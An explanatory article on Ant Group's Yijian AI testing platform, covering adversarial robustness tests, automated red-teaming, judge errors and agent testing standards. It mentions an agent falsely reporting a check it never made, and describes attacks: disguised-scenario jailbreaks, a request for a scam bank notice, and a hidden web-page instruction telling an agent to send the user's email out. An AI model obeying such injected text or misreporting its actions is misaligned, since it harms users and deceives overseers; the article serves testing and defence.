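# Yijian (蚁鉴): Ant Group's platform for testing AI models, 2022 to 2026

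## The first release in 2022: testing whether models withstand altered inputs

Yijian (蚁鉴) is a platform on which developers test AI models for weaknesses. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay, released it in September 2022 with Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that tests and certifies technology. The name combines the character for "ant" with one meaning "mirror" or "examine", and some English pages write it as AntJian. The first version measured robustness, or how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are noisy, shifted or deliberately altered. In July 2023, Ant added tests for generative models, which produce text or images. It later sold the platform in a suite with a product that filters risky inputs and outputs.

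Chinese descriptions of such products use the word anquan (安全), which covers both security against attackers and safety from harm, so English versions vary. In its English press release for the launch, Ant Group called Yijian an "AI security testing platform". AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference*, a machine-made summary of a post on Ant's technology blog, calls it an "AI safety detection product". The English name of one of Ant's laboratories varies too. Its Chinese name, 蚂蚁AI安全实验室, appears in 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Ant Group (2026) translated this as "AI Security Lab" in an English press release of July 2026, while TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026), published the same day, has "AI Safety Lab". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a Georgetown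 University research centre's translation of a Chinese national standard on generative AI, uses both English words in its title, with "Cybersecurity" in the first half and "Safety" in the second. For the 2022 release, "security" fits better because the tests dealt with inputs that somebody had altered on purpose.

### Why a payments company tests its models

Besides making payments, people use outside services in the Alipay app to order meals, hail taxis and book tickets, as the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tech company Ant Group launches AI life assistant* (2024) describes. Each of these activities gives somebody a reason to cheat. OECD's *Ant Group's AI System Prevents Fraud and Protects Millions of Users* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links to a news report that gives a headline figure of 160,000 bad accounts that Ant stopped in the first half of 2022. Ant's system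 handles billions of transactions a day and completes the full risk check of a transaction within 10 milliseconds, according to AntTech's *Ant Group’s 2022 Technical Highlights*, another machine summary of a company post. A model makes the decision because no person can review a payment in that time.

A fraudster who sends a payment finds out at once whether it went through, and can change something and try again. The World Internet Conference (2021) called fraud and money laundering "increasingly concealed and varied" in its description of a graph-analysis system that Ant built with Tsinghua. In a call for research proposals, Ant Group (2021) treated current learning systems as vulnerable to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The company wanted researchers to model the contest between criminal groups and its risk controls as a game,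 and to build gang-detection models that still work when gangs change their behaviour. Other projects in the call concerned attacks on face payment and tampering with the identity of devices. Ant said the attacks on devices continued while privacy rules reduced the data it could collect from each phone.

*A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack on face recognition. A team from the Chinese company RealAI processed a photograph of a face with an algorithm, printed the result, stuck it to a pair of glasses and unlocked 19 models of phone. In a CAICT presentation, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, Wang (2023) listed the case among the events that had damaged trust in AI.

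Ant treats robustness as one of four pillars of what it calls trustworthy AI, along with explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Wang Weiqiang, who directed a machine intelligence department in Ant's security business, described the four after the launch, in remarks summarized in AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications*. Explainability means that people can understand why a model made a decision, and Ant pursued it by combining models with knowledge graphs, which are structured stores of facts. Ant included privacy protection and fairness partly because of the law, including China's Personal Information Protection Law, and it tracked unfair outcomes in search, marketing, security and credit. *FinBrain 2.0* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2022), a research paper from Ant and Zhejiang University, lists much the same four properties as the ones that financial AI had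 yet to achieve adequately.

### The launch

Ant presented Yijian at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, almost certainly on 1 September 2022. The conference ran from 1 to 3 September, as Wang (2022) reported for China Daily in *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. AntTech dates the launch to 1 September, but the English press release is dated 3 September and says "today announced". A participant outside Ant supports the earlier date. OPPO Amber Lab's *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, a summary of a post from the phone maker's security laboratory, places the launch at the Trustworthy AI Forum at the West Bank Art Museum on 1 September. CAICT co-hosted that forum, and its Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute joined the launch. The press release also covers two other products, one of them a platform for computing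 on private data. AntTech's *Trusted Privacy Computing Summit at the 2022 World AI Conference* dates the meeting on that subject to 3 September, so Ant probably delayed its English announcement until all three products were out.

Ant Group promised developers a single service covering work "from adversarial tests to defense and reinforcements", which would let them recognise and predict a model's risks "through a single click". Ant's own computing engine was said to improve performance "by dozens of times". At first the platform tested only robustness, one of its four pillars, with more functions planned. The tests were free, according to AntTech.

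Ant also called Yijian the industry's first industrial-grade testing platform for all types of data, meaning text, images, tables and sequences. The claim depends heavily on the words "industrial-grade" and "all types of data", because research groups had been releasing toolkits that combine attacks and defences since 2016, as Li and colleagues note. The range of data would have been more distinctive than gathering attacks in one place, if the platform worked equally well for all four types.

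### How a robustness test works

The tester starts with a model F, an input x and the correct answer y. The aim is to find an adversarial example, an input x′ that differs only slightly from x but makes the model go wrong. Li and colleagues write the condition as F(x′) ≠ y, with the distance between x and x′ no greater than a limit ε. In practice the tester usually searches for such an input by solving

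maximise L(F(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The double bars stand for a measure of distance. For an image this might be the largest change to any single pixel, or the combined size of all the changes.

If testers can see inside the model (a white-box attack), they can use calculus to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel once, by ε, in that direction. Stronger methods take many small steps, bring the image back within the permitted range after each one, and repeat the process from several starting points. One explanation for why such small changes matter is that their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 784 pixels of a small image by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have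 an average size of 0.1 and every pixel moves by 0.05 in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9, although no pixel has changed much. Researchers still dispute whether this is the cause.

In a black-box attack, an outsider sees only the model's answers and has to work by trial and error. This is closer to a fraudster's position. But companies have reason to test in other ways too, because insiders can leak information about a model, and attackers can train a copy of it to practise on.

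Once the search is done, testers can score the results in several ways. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and an attack flips 380 of those 950 to a wrong answer. The attack success rate is 380/950, or 40%. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right under attack, is (950 − 380)/1,000, or 57%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because their denominators differ. Li and colleagues define a third figure, which divides all the wrong answers under attack by all the inputs. If the 50 inputs that the model already had wrong stay wrong, this comes to 43%. A reported "attack rate" could therefore mean 40% or 43% for the same model.

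The last stage is hardening the model. In adversarial training, the most common method, developers add the successful x′ to the training data with their correct labels and train the model again, usually generating new ones as training goes on. They then create new attacks against the retrained model, because it has already seen the old adversarial examples and resisting them would prove little. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so Li and colleagues want evaluators to report that accuracy too. For a payments company, a fraud model that resists manipulation but blocks more honest customers may be no improvement.

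This approach suits images best because pixels take a continuous range of values and a small enough change is invisible to people. Words can't be changed gradually in this way, so the tester swaps characters for look-alikes or words for near-synonyms and keeps the swaps that raise the loss. The tester must also check that a reader would still take the same meaning from the sentence. For text, the tester measures distance by counting edits or estimating how much the meaning has changed.

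Much of a payment company's fraud data is in tables, which need a different restriction. A record might include the amount, the time, the device, the age of the account and the number of past complaints against it. A fraudster can split a payment of 5,000 yuan into ten of 500, wait until the afternoon or buy another phone, but cannot make the account older or remove the complaints. The tester has to replace the simple distance limit with a set of records that the fraudster could actually produce, and the fields must be consistent with one another (a smaller payment leaves a larger balance). A test that lets every field change will report failures that no criminal could cause, while one that allows only small changes will miss the split payment, which changes the numbers a lot but is easy for the fraudster to make.

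### What a score depends on

Every x′ that fools the model proves a failure, but an attack that finds none proves much less, because a better attack might have found some. If the model with 57% robust accuracy were tested with a weaker attack that flipped only 95 of the 950, the success rate would fall to 10% and robust accuracy would rise to 85.5%, even though the model was unchanged. Some defences produce this effect, by accident or by design, by obscuring the gradient, which a white-box attacker uses to decide how to alter an input. The inputs that fool the model still exist, but the attack is less likely to find them.

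A model's robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst permitted inputs. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines evaluation as a search for the lower bound of a model's robustness within a fixed number of attack steps. Testers cannot find the exact bound for large networks, because computing the smallest change that fools one belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. They can only lower their estimate by attacking harder. Li and colleagues warn against using attacks designed for another kind of model and against running an attack only on its default settings. The second warning applies to a one-click test, where somebody else has chosen the settings. Such a test can still be rigorous, and Liu and colleagues sought a method with no settings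 to tune, but users need to know which attacks the test runs.

A single number summarizes a model's robustness poorly, even when the attack is well chosen. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Tsinghua's computer science department, addressed this problem, though Ant's announcements do not connect Yijian to it. Dong and coauthors had also plotted accuracy against the size of the change and against the number of queries to the model. In one comparison that Li and colleagues reproduce, an ordinary image network and a specially defended one had both fallen to zero accuracy by 20,000 queries, but the ordinary network had lost its accuracy more slowly. A single score at 20,000 queries would have ranked them equal, yet the difference would matter in a system that locks attackers out after a few hundred attempts.

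According to AntTech, Ant had a scoring system for robustness, which it defined broadly to include noise in the data and drift (gradual change in what the data look like) as well as attacks. This is sensible for a business, but it makes a combined score harder to interpret, because a model can cope well with blurred photographs and badly with deliberate attacks.

Neither the press release nor the summaries of Ant's posts name any attack, test dataset or value of ε. They also give no results for any model, before or after hardening. The claim that the engine is "dozens of times" faster has no baseline, so it could mean faster than an ordinary processor, an open-source toolkit or Ant's own earlier code. Speed would matter, since 100 attack steps on each of 1,000 inputs already require 100,000 passes through the model. A faster engine lets a tester run more steps, but it could also just run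 a weak attack more quickly. AntTech mentions more than 1,000 AI-related patents behind the platform, which reflect Ant's research effort but don't measure how many bad inputs the tests find. Developers who ran the tests may have seen the attacks listed in their results, but readers of the announcements had no figure they could compare with another tool's.

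## Yijian 2.0 in 2023: using one generative model to test another

Ant and Tsinghua presented Yijian 2.0 at the same conference the following year, on 7 July 2023. *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0”* (2023), an article on Huanqiu, the news site of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes three free tools. A new one tested whether the output of generative models was safe, another scored explanations of how AI systems reach their decisions, and the third tested robustness, as in 2022. Developers could connect a model through its API, the interface other programs use to call it, without writing test code. Ant said the tools suited complex business in finance, education, culture, healthcare and e-commerce. Other companies responded similarly to the spread of chatbots. Eleven days later, SenseTime (2023) announced SenseTrust, a set of tools for data processing, model evaluation and the governance of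 applications.

Generative models needed a different kind of test. A robustness test starts from a known correct answer, but a question to a chatbot about debt has thousands of acceptable replies, so a person or a program has to judge whether each reply is acceptable. The tester also has to write the questions, since there is no stock of labelled payments to use.

### The risks Ant named and the rules behind them

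According to Huanqiu, the platform could identify "hundreds" of risks in three classes: data security, content security and technology ethics. Ant gave personal privacy, ideology, crime, and bias and discrimination as examples. Privacy presumably falls under data security, ideology and crime under content security, and bias and discrimination under ethics. Elsewhere in the article the figure is "hundreds of dimensions", which may mean something different. For example, 30 risks each tested in ten kinds of conversation would make 300 dimensions.

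CAICT, Tsinghua and Ant released a white paper on trustworthy AI at the same forum. AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, a summary of Ant's post about the white paper, outlines five chapters. The third covers large models, including attacks, security risks and fairness, and the fourth covers testing tools and case analyses. Neither AntTech's outline nor Huanqiu's article includes a full list of risks, which would belong in one of these chapters.

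Chinese regulators had already grouped ideology with privacy and bias. Two months before the launch, TC260, the national committee on information security standards, published *人工智能安全标准化白皮书* (2023), a white paper whose introduction names online ideology, data and personal information as areas where generative AI had brought new risks. Seven government departments then issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, according to the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security at Zhejiang University. Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and, in the same list, to prevent discrimination and respect other people's privacy. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the Measures to 13 July 2023, six days after Ant's launch, and treats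 them as the start of China's risk-based supervision of generative services.

A technical document of February 2024 added more detailed requirements. It required providers to assess the safety of their training data and models, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The standards committee developed the document into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which CSET translated and which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. Ant's four examples fit roughly into three of the groups.

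| Examples Ant named in 2023 | Group in the 2025 standard | Risks in the group | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology, crime | Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Bias and discrimination | Discriminatory content | 9 | 450 |
| None | Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Personal privacy | Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| None | Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | 40 |

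The "socialist core values" group includes terrorism, pornography and harmful false information as well as subversion and separatism. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but a provider needs at least 2,000, so it can choose how to distribute the other 870. The standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. A developer preparing such a service would therefore have little use for a test that left out ideology. Ant and Tsinghua both helped draft the standard, so its resemblance to Ant's 2023 classes may partly reflect their influence.

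None of Ant's four examples covers factual errors, which matter a great deal in medicine and finance. Jia and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot about 50 common prescription drugs. Of its 500 answers, 54% agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts thought 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The risks Ant didn't publish may have included such errors, and the 2025 standard includes them for sensitive services.

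Ant's classes also sort failures by the harm they do. Jia and colleagues derived 28 types of risk from 523 incidents and sorted them first by cause. In 255 incidents the fault arose inside the model, and in the other 268 an outsider deliberately provoked it. For example, a chatbot that reveals a phone number might have recalled it by accident or might have given in to an attempt to extract it. The harm is the same, but the developer would need a different remedy in each case.

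### How one model tests another

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find the inputs that make it behave badly. In the automated form, a tester chooses a risk and a setting, such as unfair treatment of borrowers by a bank's chatbot. A generator, itself a language model, writes the questions. Software sends them to the target model through its API and collects the answers. A judge, which can be a person, a set of rules or a third model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The software then counts the failures under each risk and compiles a report. In the next round, the generator writes variations on the questions that drew unsafe answers, to try to find more. *AutoRed* (2025) describes such a system, which starts without human-written examples, uses invented personas to vary its questions and refines them over repeated rounds.

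Ant described some of these steps at the launch, including the API connection, the categories of risk and the final report. Li Junkui, who headed technology in Ant's security business group, said Yijian 2.0 simulated criminal operators and automatically generated very large sets of test questions. One generative "robot" tried to lure the target model into bad answers, like a "security hacker" who looked for faults 24 hours a day. Li compared the two models to an examiner and an athlete who both improve by competing, which implies that the results of one round shape the next. He did not explain whether Ant retrained the generator on the questions that worked or only had it rewrite them. Huanqiu's article contains nothing about who or what judged the answers.

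Ant researchers published a more detailed method the following year in *TroubleLLM* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained a language model to write test questions. The paper does not mention Yijian, so it is evidence of what Ant's researchers were trying, not of what the platform ran. The tester can give the model a keyword, a topic with a sample sentence, or an example of a manipulative style to imitate. Choosing the topic is useful because a chatbot built for finance may refuse every question on other subjects, and would then pass a general test of discrimination without answering anything. The tester needs to ask it about discrimination in lending instead.

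Xu and colleagues taught the generator which questions were effective by comparing two chatbots' answers to the same question. They treated ChatGPT's answer as the safe reference. If the answer from BELLE, an open Chinese model, differed widely from it, they assumed the question had probably misled BELLE. They used this comparison because they had no reliable model for judging answers in every field, and because reading harmful text all day damages the health of human experts. The comparison had low recall, which means it missed many risky answers. It would also miss any question that misled both chatbots in the same way.

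The method made the questions more effective. In a test on gender, the average toxicity score of ChatGPT's replies was 9.60 with this training and 8.28 without it. But when three trained annotators rated the toxicity of replies from 1 to 5, replies to TroubleLLM's questions averaged 2.66 and replies to an existing set, which people had written and a model had expanded, averaged 2.64, a difference too small to matter. The generator's main advantage is producing new questions on a chosen subject cheaply.

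New questions are valuable because models memorize old ones. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Trusted Evaluation System for Safe Deployment of Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT could answer some questions from public test sets correctly even after they had garbled the passage that contained the answer. It had probably seen the material in training. Every kind of small change they made to the input, from typing errors to missing words, also altered at least 27% of its answers. A safe answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, and a generator that can produce 50 versions gives the tester much more evidence.

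### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a target model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are unsafe. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers, or 180, and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 safe ones, or 294. The report will show 474 unsafe answers, a rate of 4.7%, when the true rate is 2%. About 62% of the flagged answers are safe. This happens even with a fairly good judge, because safe answers are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false failures than real ones.

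In general, if p is the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A tester who knows s and f can calculate the true rate. Here it is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02. To learn s and f, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some answers it passed. Ant published neither figure for Yijian 2.0.

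The judge's errors can decide whether a model passes. Under the 2025 standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. The judge in the example would fail a model if slightly more than 8% of its answers were unsafe. A more lenient judge, which caught 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, would pass a model even if 15% of its answers were unsafe. When providers check their training data, the standard already requires at least 96% of the sampled items to be acceptable if people do the checking, and at least 98% if keyword filters or classifiers do. The higher threshold for software makes sense if software misses harmful items that a person would notice.

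Errors also accumulate when the results feed back into the system. A generator that learns from the 294 false alarms will get better at writing questions that confuse the judge. If the developer retrains the target model on the same list, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests. To check for this, the standard requires providers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religious belief, gender and health, as well as at least 500 that it should refuse.

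Even with a perfect judge, repeated rounds make the failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 ordinary questions produce 20 failures, and the generator then writes another 1,000 questions modelled on those 20, which produce 200 failures. The failure rate rises from 2% in the first round to 11% overall, although the model has not changed. The rate rises because the generator is good at finding weaknesses, which is what a developer wants. But the combined rate does not measure how often customers will see an unsafe answer, and it is a fair basis for comparing two models only if both faced the same questions.

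Testers can avoid using the judge if they limit the answers a model can give. Ye and colleagues converted 12 public datasets into multiple-choice questions, so that software only had to read the chosen letter, and ran more than a million queries. The method works for arithmetic and reading comprehension. It would be much less useful for testing how a chatbot responds to a request for help with a scam, because a model can pick the right option in a quiz and still write the fraudulent message.

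Several judge models can also vote. Jia and colleagues had six language models analyse incident reports and passed the cases on which they disagreed to human experts. In a trial on 100 cases, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 for this procedure and 0.74 for people working alone. This suggests that the procedure could improve consistency, but models with similar training data may agree on the same mistakes.

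### Deception, weapons and agents

The companies that build the most capable models also study whether a model deceives people and whether it could help make a biological or chemical weapon. The public descriptions of Yijian 2.0 mention neither. Some questions about weapons might come under "crime", but a judge without specialist knowledge can't easily tell a usable answer from a confident wrong one. Chinese testers have since begun to look at specialist knowledge. A data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published tests of how models handle professional questions in science and technology, according to Xinhuanet's *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026). Some of the models still had several kinds of safety problem.

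Deception is harder to detect with a test that looks only at the content of answers. The answer "I checked the account and found nothing unusual" contains nothing private, criminal or discriminatory, but it is deceptive if the model never made the check. To detect this, the judge would need a record of what the model did. The national standard does not list deception by the model among its 31 risks either. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their three-level grading and recommend that specialists assess them separately, so Ant's omissions were not unusual in China.

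The 2023 descriptions do not mention agents, which are models that take actions such as sending a payment. By July 2026 Ant was working on them, and TechNode reported that Ant's laboratory had released an open-source guardrail model for agents. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) warns that safety testing is getting harder as AI risks become more varied and complex.

### Scoring an explanation

The explainability tool was meant to measure the quality of the reasons given for a model's decisions. A bank that blocks a payment may have to tell the customer why, and software can produce a reason for almost any decision. Huanqiu reported that the tool scored explanations using more than 20 indicators across seven dimensions, including completeness, accuracy and stability. Ant did not define these three terms in the announcement, but researchers commonly use them in ways that a tester could measure.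 The tool combined AI techniques with experts' prior knowledge and drew on visualization, logical reasoning and causal inference.

A fraud model might give an average payment a score of 0.10 and a particular payment 0.80. The explanation attributes 0.40 of the difference to a new device, 0.20 to the amount and 0.05 to the time of day. These add up to 0.65 of the 0.70 difference, so the explanation is about 93% complete. To check its accuracy, the tester replaces the new device with the customer's usual one and runs the model again. The score should fall to about 0.40. If it falls only to 0.70, the device mattered less than the explanation indicated, or mattered only in combination with something else. To check stability, the tester changes the amount by one yuan and sees whether the explanation stays much the same.

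Stability also matters when a business keeps updating its models. *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) lists explanations that stop working after a model changes as one of the main causes of explainability risk in digital finance. An explanation method that scored well in January may describe the March version of the model badly. But even a perfectly stable explanation can be useless, such as telling every customer whose payment is blocked that "This payment was unusual".

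Huanqiu's article names only three of the seven dimensions and gives no formulas for the indicators or rule for combining them. Its most important omission is how the tool uses expert knowledge. Suppose a credit model relies on an applicant's postcode, and an accurate explanation shows this. An expert who thinks the decision should depend on income and repayment history may find the explanation implausible. If the tool gives higher scores to explanations that match expert opinion, it will score a reassuring explanation above a true one, and the developer will not learn about the fault. If it compares explanations only with the model's behaviour, the true explanation will score well, and the expert can then object to the model itself.

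## From 2023 to 2026: testing and defence in one suite

Testing can show a developer which questions draw unsafe answers from a chatbot, but it does not stop those answers from reaching customers, so Ant paired Yijian with Tianjian (天鉴), which filters risky questions and answers while a model is in use. It named the suite Yitianjian (蚁天鉴), putting the first character of Tianjian in the middle of Yijian (蚁鉴). English versions mix up the three names. AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024) uses "Ant-Jian" for both the suite and the testing platform, but it gives the clearest account of the suite's two platforms, one for testing models and the other for defending them. Other AntTech summaries call the whole suite "Ant Tianjian".

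It is uncertain when and where Ant first announced the suite. At the 2023 Pujiang Innovation Forum, the company presented controls on a model's data, training and use together with three defence technologies, according to AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI* (2023). In a speech in Guangzhou on 19 December, Wang Weiqiang, by then chief scientist of Ant's security laboratory, presented Yijian 2.0 and Tianjian as parts of one publicly available suite, according to AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang’s Speech on Large‑Model Security*.

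That summary gives no year for the December speech. It was probably 2023, because Yijian 2.0 had come out that July and the suite existed by the following April, but neither fact rules out December 2024. AntTech's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety* describes the suite in its account of a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2024. By then, the suite covered all three subjects of Yijian 2.0's tests (generated content, robustness and explanations) and added risk control.

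### Testing before release, filtering afterwards

Wang Weiqiang gave the two products different roles. Yijian 2.0 scanned a model before its release, generating tens of thousands of test samples a day and attacking it with them. Tianjian filtered content, protected private data and enforced rules on ethics and compliance once the model was in use.

Even tens of thousands of samples a day may give thin coverage. Suppose a tester spreads 30,000 questions evenly over 300 kinds of risk, so that each kind gets 100. A model with a 3% chance of failing each question would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of passing all 100. Passing every question on one kind of risk in a day is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In its summary, AntTech also does not specify whether the daily figure was for one model or for every model on the platform.

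Tianjian checked each user's question against a large store of safety knowledge and had separate modules for answering risky questions. AntTech lists "fence, rapid, and scenario-based defenses" without defining them. "Rapid" probably refers to rules that staff can add as soon as they discover a new attack, and "scenario-based" to rules for one business. For example, a bank may want its chatbot to explain what a bond is but never recommend one.

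Using a separate model to filter questions and answers takes extra computing power, as 智东西 notes in its report on one of Ant's newer safety tools. If the filter waits for the complete answer, the user may already have read something harmful, but checking more often uses more computing power. A filter also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an attacker who gets past it can exploit the same weaknesses. Wang Weiqiang wanted "slow" work on the model as well as "fast" removal of bad content. Ant screened training data for harmful material and trained its models further on feedback from people and from other models.

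### The cycle of testing and repair

By August 2026, the suite ran in a closed cycle of "evaluation, defence and operation", according to *IDC报告聚焦生成式AI安全*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITBear. The article does not break the cycle into steps, but such a cycle usually starts with a test that collects the model's failures. Developers look for patterns in the failures and change the filter, the model or both. They repeat the test and put the system into use if the results are good enough. Operators then watch for new attacks and add them to the next test.

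Developers can change a filter in minutes and undo the change as easily. Retraining takes longer and can alter answers on unrelated subjects, so developers need to repeat the whole test, not just the part the model failed. ITBear adds that the suite can repair a model's safety problems automatically and guide the model towards safe reasoning, but doesn't explain how. The suite might attach an instruction to each risky question, which would change the answer without retraining.

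As with adversarial training, the second test needs new questions. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 questions about fraud. Many of the 100 ask for a "fake bank text message", so the developer blocks that phrase and others like it until the filter stops all 100 answers. When the tester repeats the 1,000 questions, the failure rate is 0%. The tester then asks 1,000 new questions, which would also have drawn 100 unsafe answers without the filter. One contains none of the blocked phrases but asks for a short notice from the bank's security desk that will get customers to read out their codes. The filter stops 30 of the 100 unsafe answers and lets 70 through, so the failure rate really fell from 10% to 7%.

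The new questions must also be about as hard as the old ones, or the comparison will measure the difference in difficulty instead of the effect of the repair. One solution is to generate 2,000 questions at the start, show the developers the results for half of them and save the rest for the second test. The old questions can still be used to check that a later change has not undone the repair. Harmless questions, like those the national standard requires, will show whether the filter now blocks too much.

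Rewording makes attacks much more likely to succeed. In tests on science and technology published in 2026, a data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics tried 313 high-risk questions on 38 models. Direct attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, according to China Science Daily's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026). Attacks disguised with an invented scenario succeeded 51.3% of the time, and adding examples to the scenario raised this to 53.8%. The testers recommended continual retesting because both the attacks and the models change quickly.

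Even new questions won't reveal a fault that the judge and the filter share. The judge in the earlier example caught 180 of 200 unsafe answers. If the filter uses the same classifier, it will block those 180 and let the other 20 through. The judge will then find no failures in the second test, although 20 unsafe answers still reach customers. This is a particular risk when one company supplies both the judge and the filter. Neither AntTech nor ITBear says whether Yijian and Tianjian share a classifier. People who check a sample of the passed answers could find some of the 20, as could a judge from another supplier.

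### A standard for attacks on language models

Ant also led the drafting of a standard for such tests, the *Large Language Model Security Testing Method*. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organization registered in Geneva, released it at the April 2024 meeting. CSA Greater China, a regional branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, describes the standard as a framework for evaluating how well language models resist adversarial attacks. The standard classifies risks and sets requirements for test data and metrics.

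Its most distinctive feature, as AntTech describes it, is a scale of four attack strengths: random (L1), blind-box (L2), black-box (L3) and white-box (L4). The scale makes it harder for a poor model to look good just because the attacks on it were weak. A 5% attack success rate would be a good result at L4, but at L1 it means that even random attempts sometimes work.

Ant contributed to two other WDTA standards that year. One covers applications built on generative models, from the choice of model to its operation. The other covers the security of the supply chain for large models. AntTech's *WDTA Releases First International Standard for Large‑Model Supply‑Chain Security* (2024) lists Microsoft, Google and Meta among that standard's contributors.

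None of these accounts connects the standards to Yijian's tests. AntTech mentions the suite in the same post as the language-model standard, but as a separate achievement. AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service, later became one of the first companies to obtain a certificate under that standard, which Ant International credited to its own risk technology. Yijian may well use the four levels, since Ant wrote them, but no published Yijian result includes one.

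### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent calls tools and acts on what it finds. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reported that the Chinese entrepreneur Fu Sheng demonstrated his agent to 550,000 livestream viewers in early 2026. It scheduled a daily news briefing, updated a website in two minutes and messaged his contacts on WeChat. The agent ran on software called OpenClaw. An expert from China's industry ministry warned that OpenClaw's broad default permissions and weak security settings could let attackers steal data or manipulate transactions.

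Tests that check only a model's answers can miss such attacks. Ant, Tsinghua and others anticipated the problem in a July 2024 white paper, which noted that evaluations concentrated on content and that complex agents were still to come, according to AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024).

By September 2025, Yitianjian had a security scan for agents and a check on MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools). The 环球网 (Huanqiu) article *2025国家网络安全周在昆明开幕,蚂蚁集团gPass等多款安全可信AI技术亮相* (2025) also lists detectors for forged documents and misused AI content, and a "zero-trust" defence for agents. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the system.

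Ant had also worked on a testing standard for agents, which WDTA unveiled at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 11 July 2025. *Single AI Agent Runtime Security Testing Standards*, a post by the security company Precize, gives the standard's number as AI-STR-04 and emphasises that it tests how an agent behaves while running. The standard links five components to the agent's surroundings: inputs and outputs, the language model, retrieval of outside documents, memory, and tools, according to AntTech's *What Is the New AI Agent Safety Testing Standard* (2025). The links matter because an attack can move between components that could each pass a separate test. For example, an agent might retrieve a document with a hidden instruction, store the instruction in memory and act on it a week later with a payment tool.

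The standard's methods include examining the model, analysing network traffic and "fuzzing" the tools, which means sending them malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether they fail. Traffic analysis shows what the agent did, such as sending a file to an unknown server, so testers can compare its actions with its answers.

AntTech credits Ant, Tsinghua and China Telecom with leading the work, alongside more than 20 other institutions. WDTA (2025) did not name Ant in its press release, so the claim that Ant co-led the standard rests on the company's account. WDTA confirmed that pilot certifications had begun in finance and healthcare. Neither AntTech nor WDTA mentioned Yijian.

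Ant and five Chinese universities then built Agent3σ, a platform for testing agents. AntTech's *Ant Group and Five Universities Unveil Agent3σ* illustrates the platform's three levels of testing with one attack. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to read the user's email and send sensitive parts to an outside address. At the first level, testers give the model the malicious text and see whether it recognises the danger. At the second, they simulate the web page and the email account and follow the attack step by step. At the third, they put up a real page, connect real tools and check whether any data leaks.

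Some models did adequately on the static text but noticeably worse once they had simulated or real tools, which a developer who ran only the first level would have missed. Agent3σ also records how often the agent completes its normal tasks, so an agent that refuses everything cannot earn a perfect safety score.

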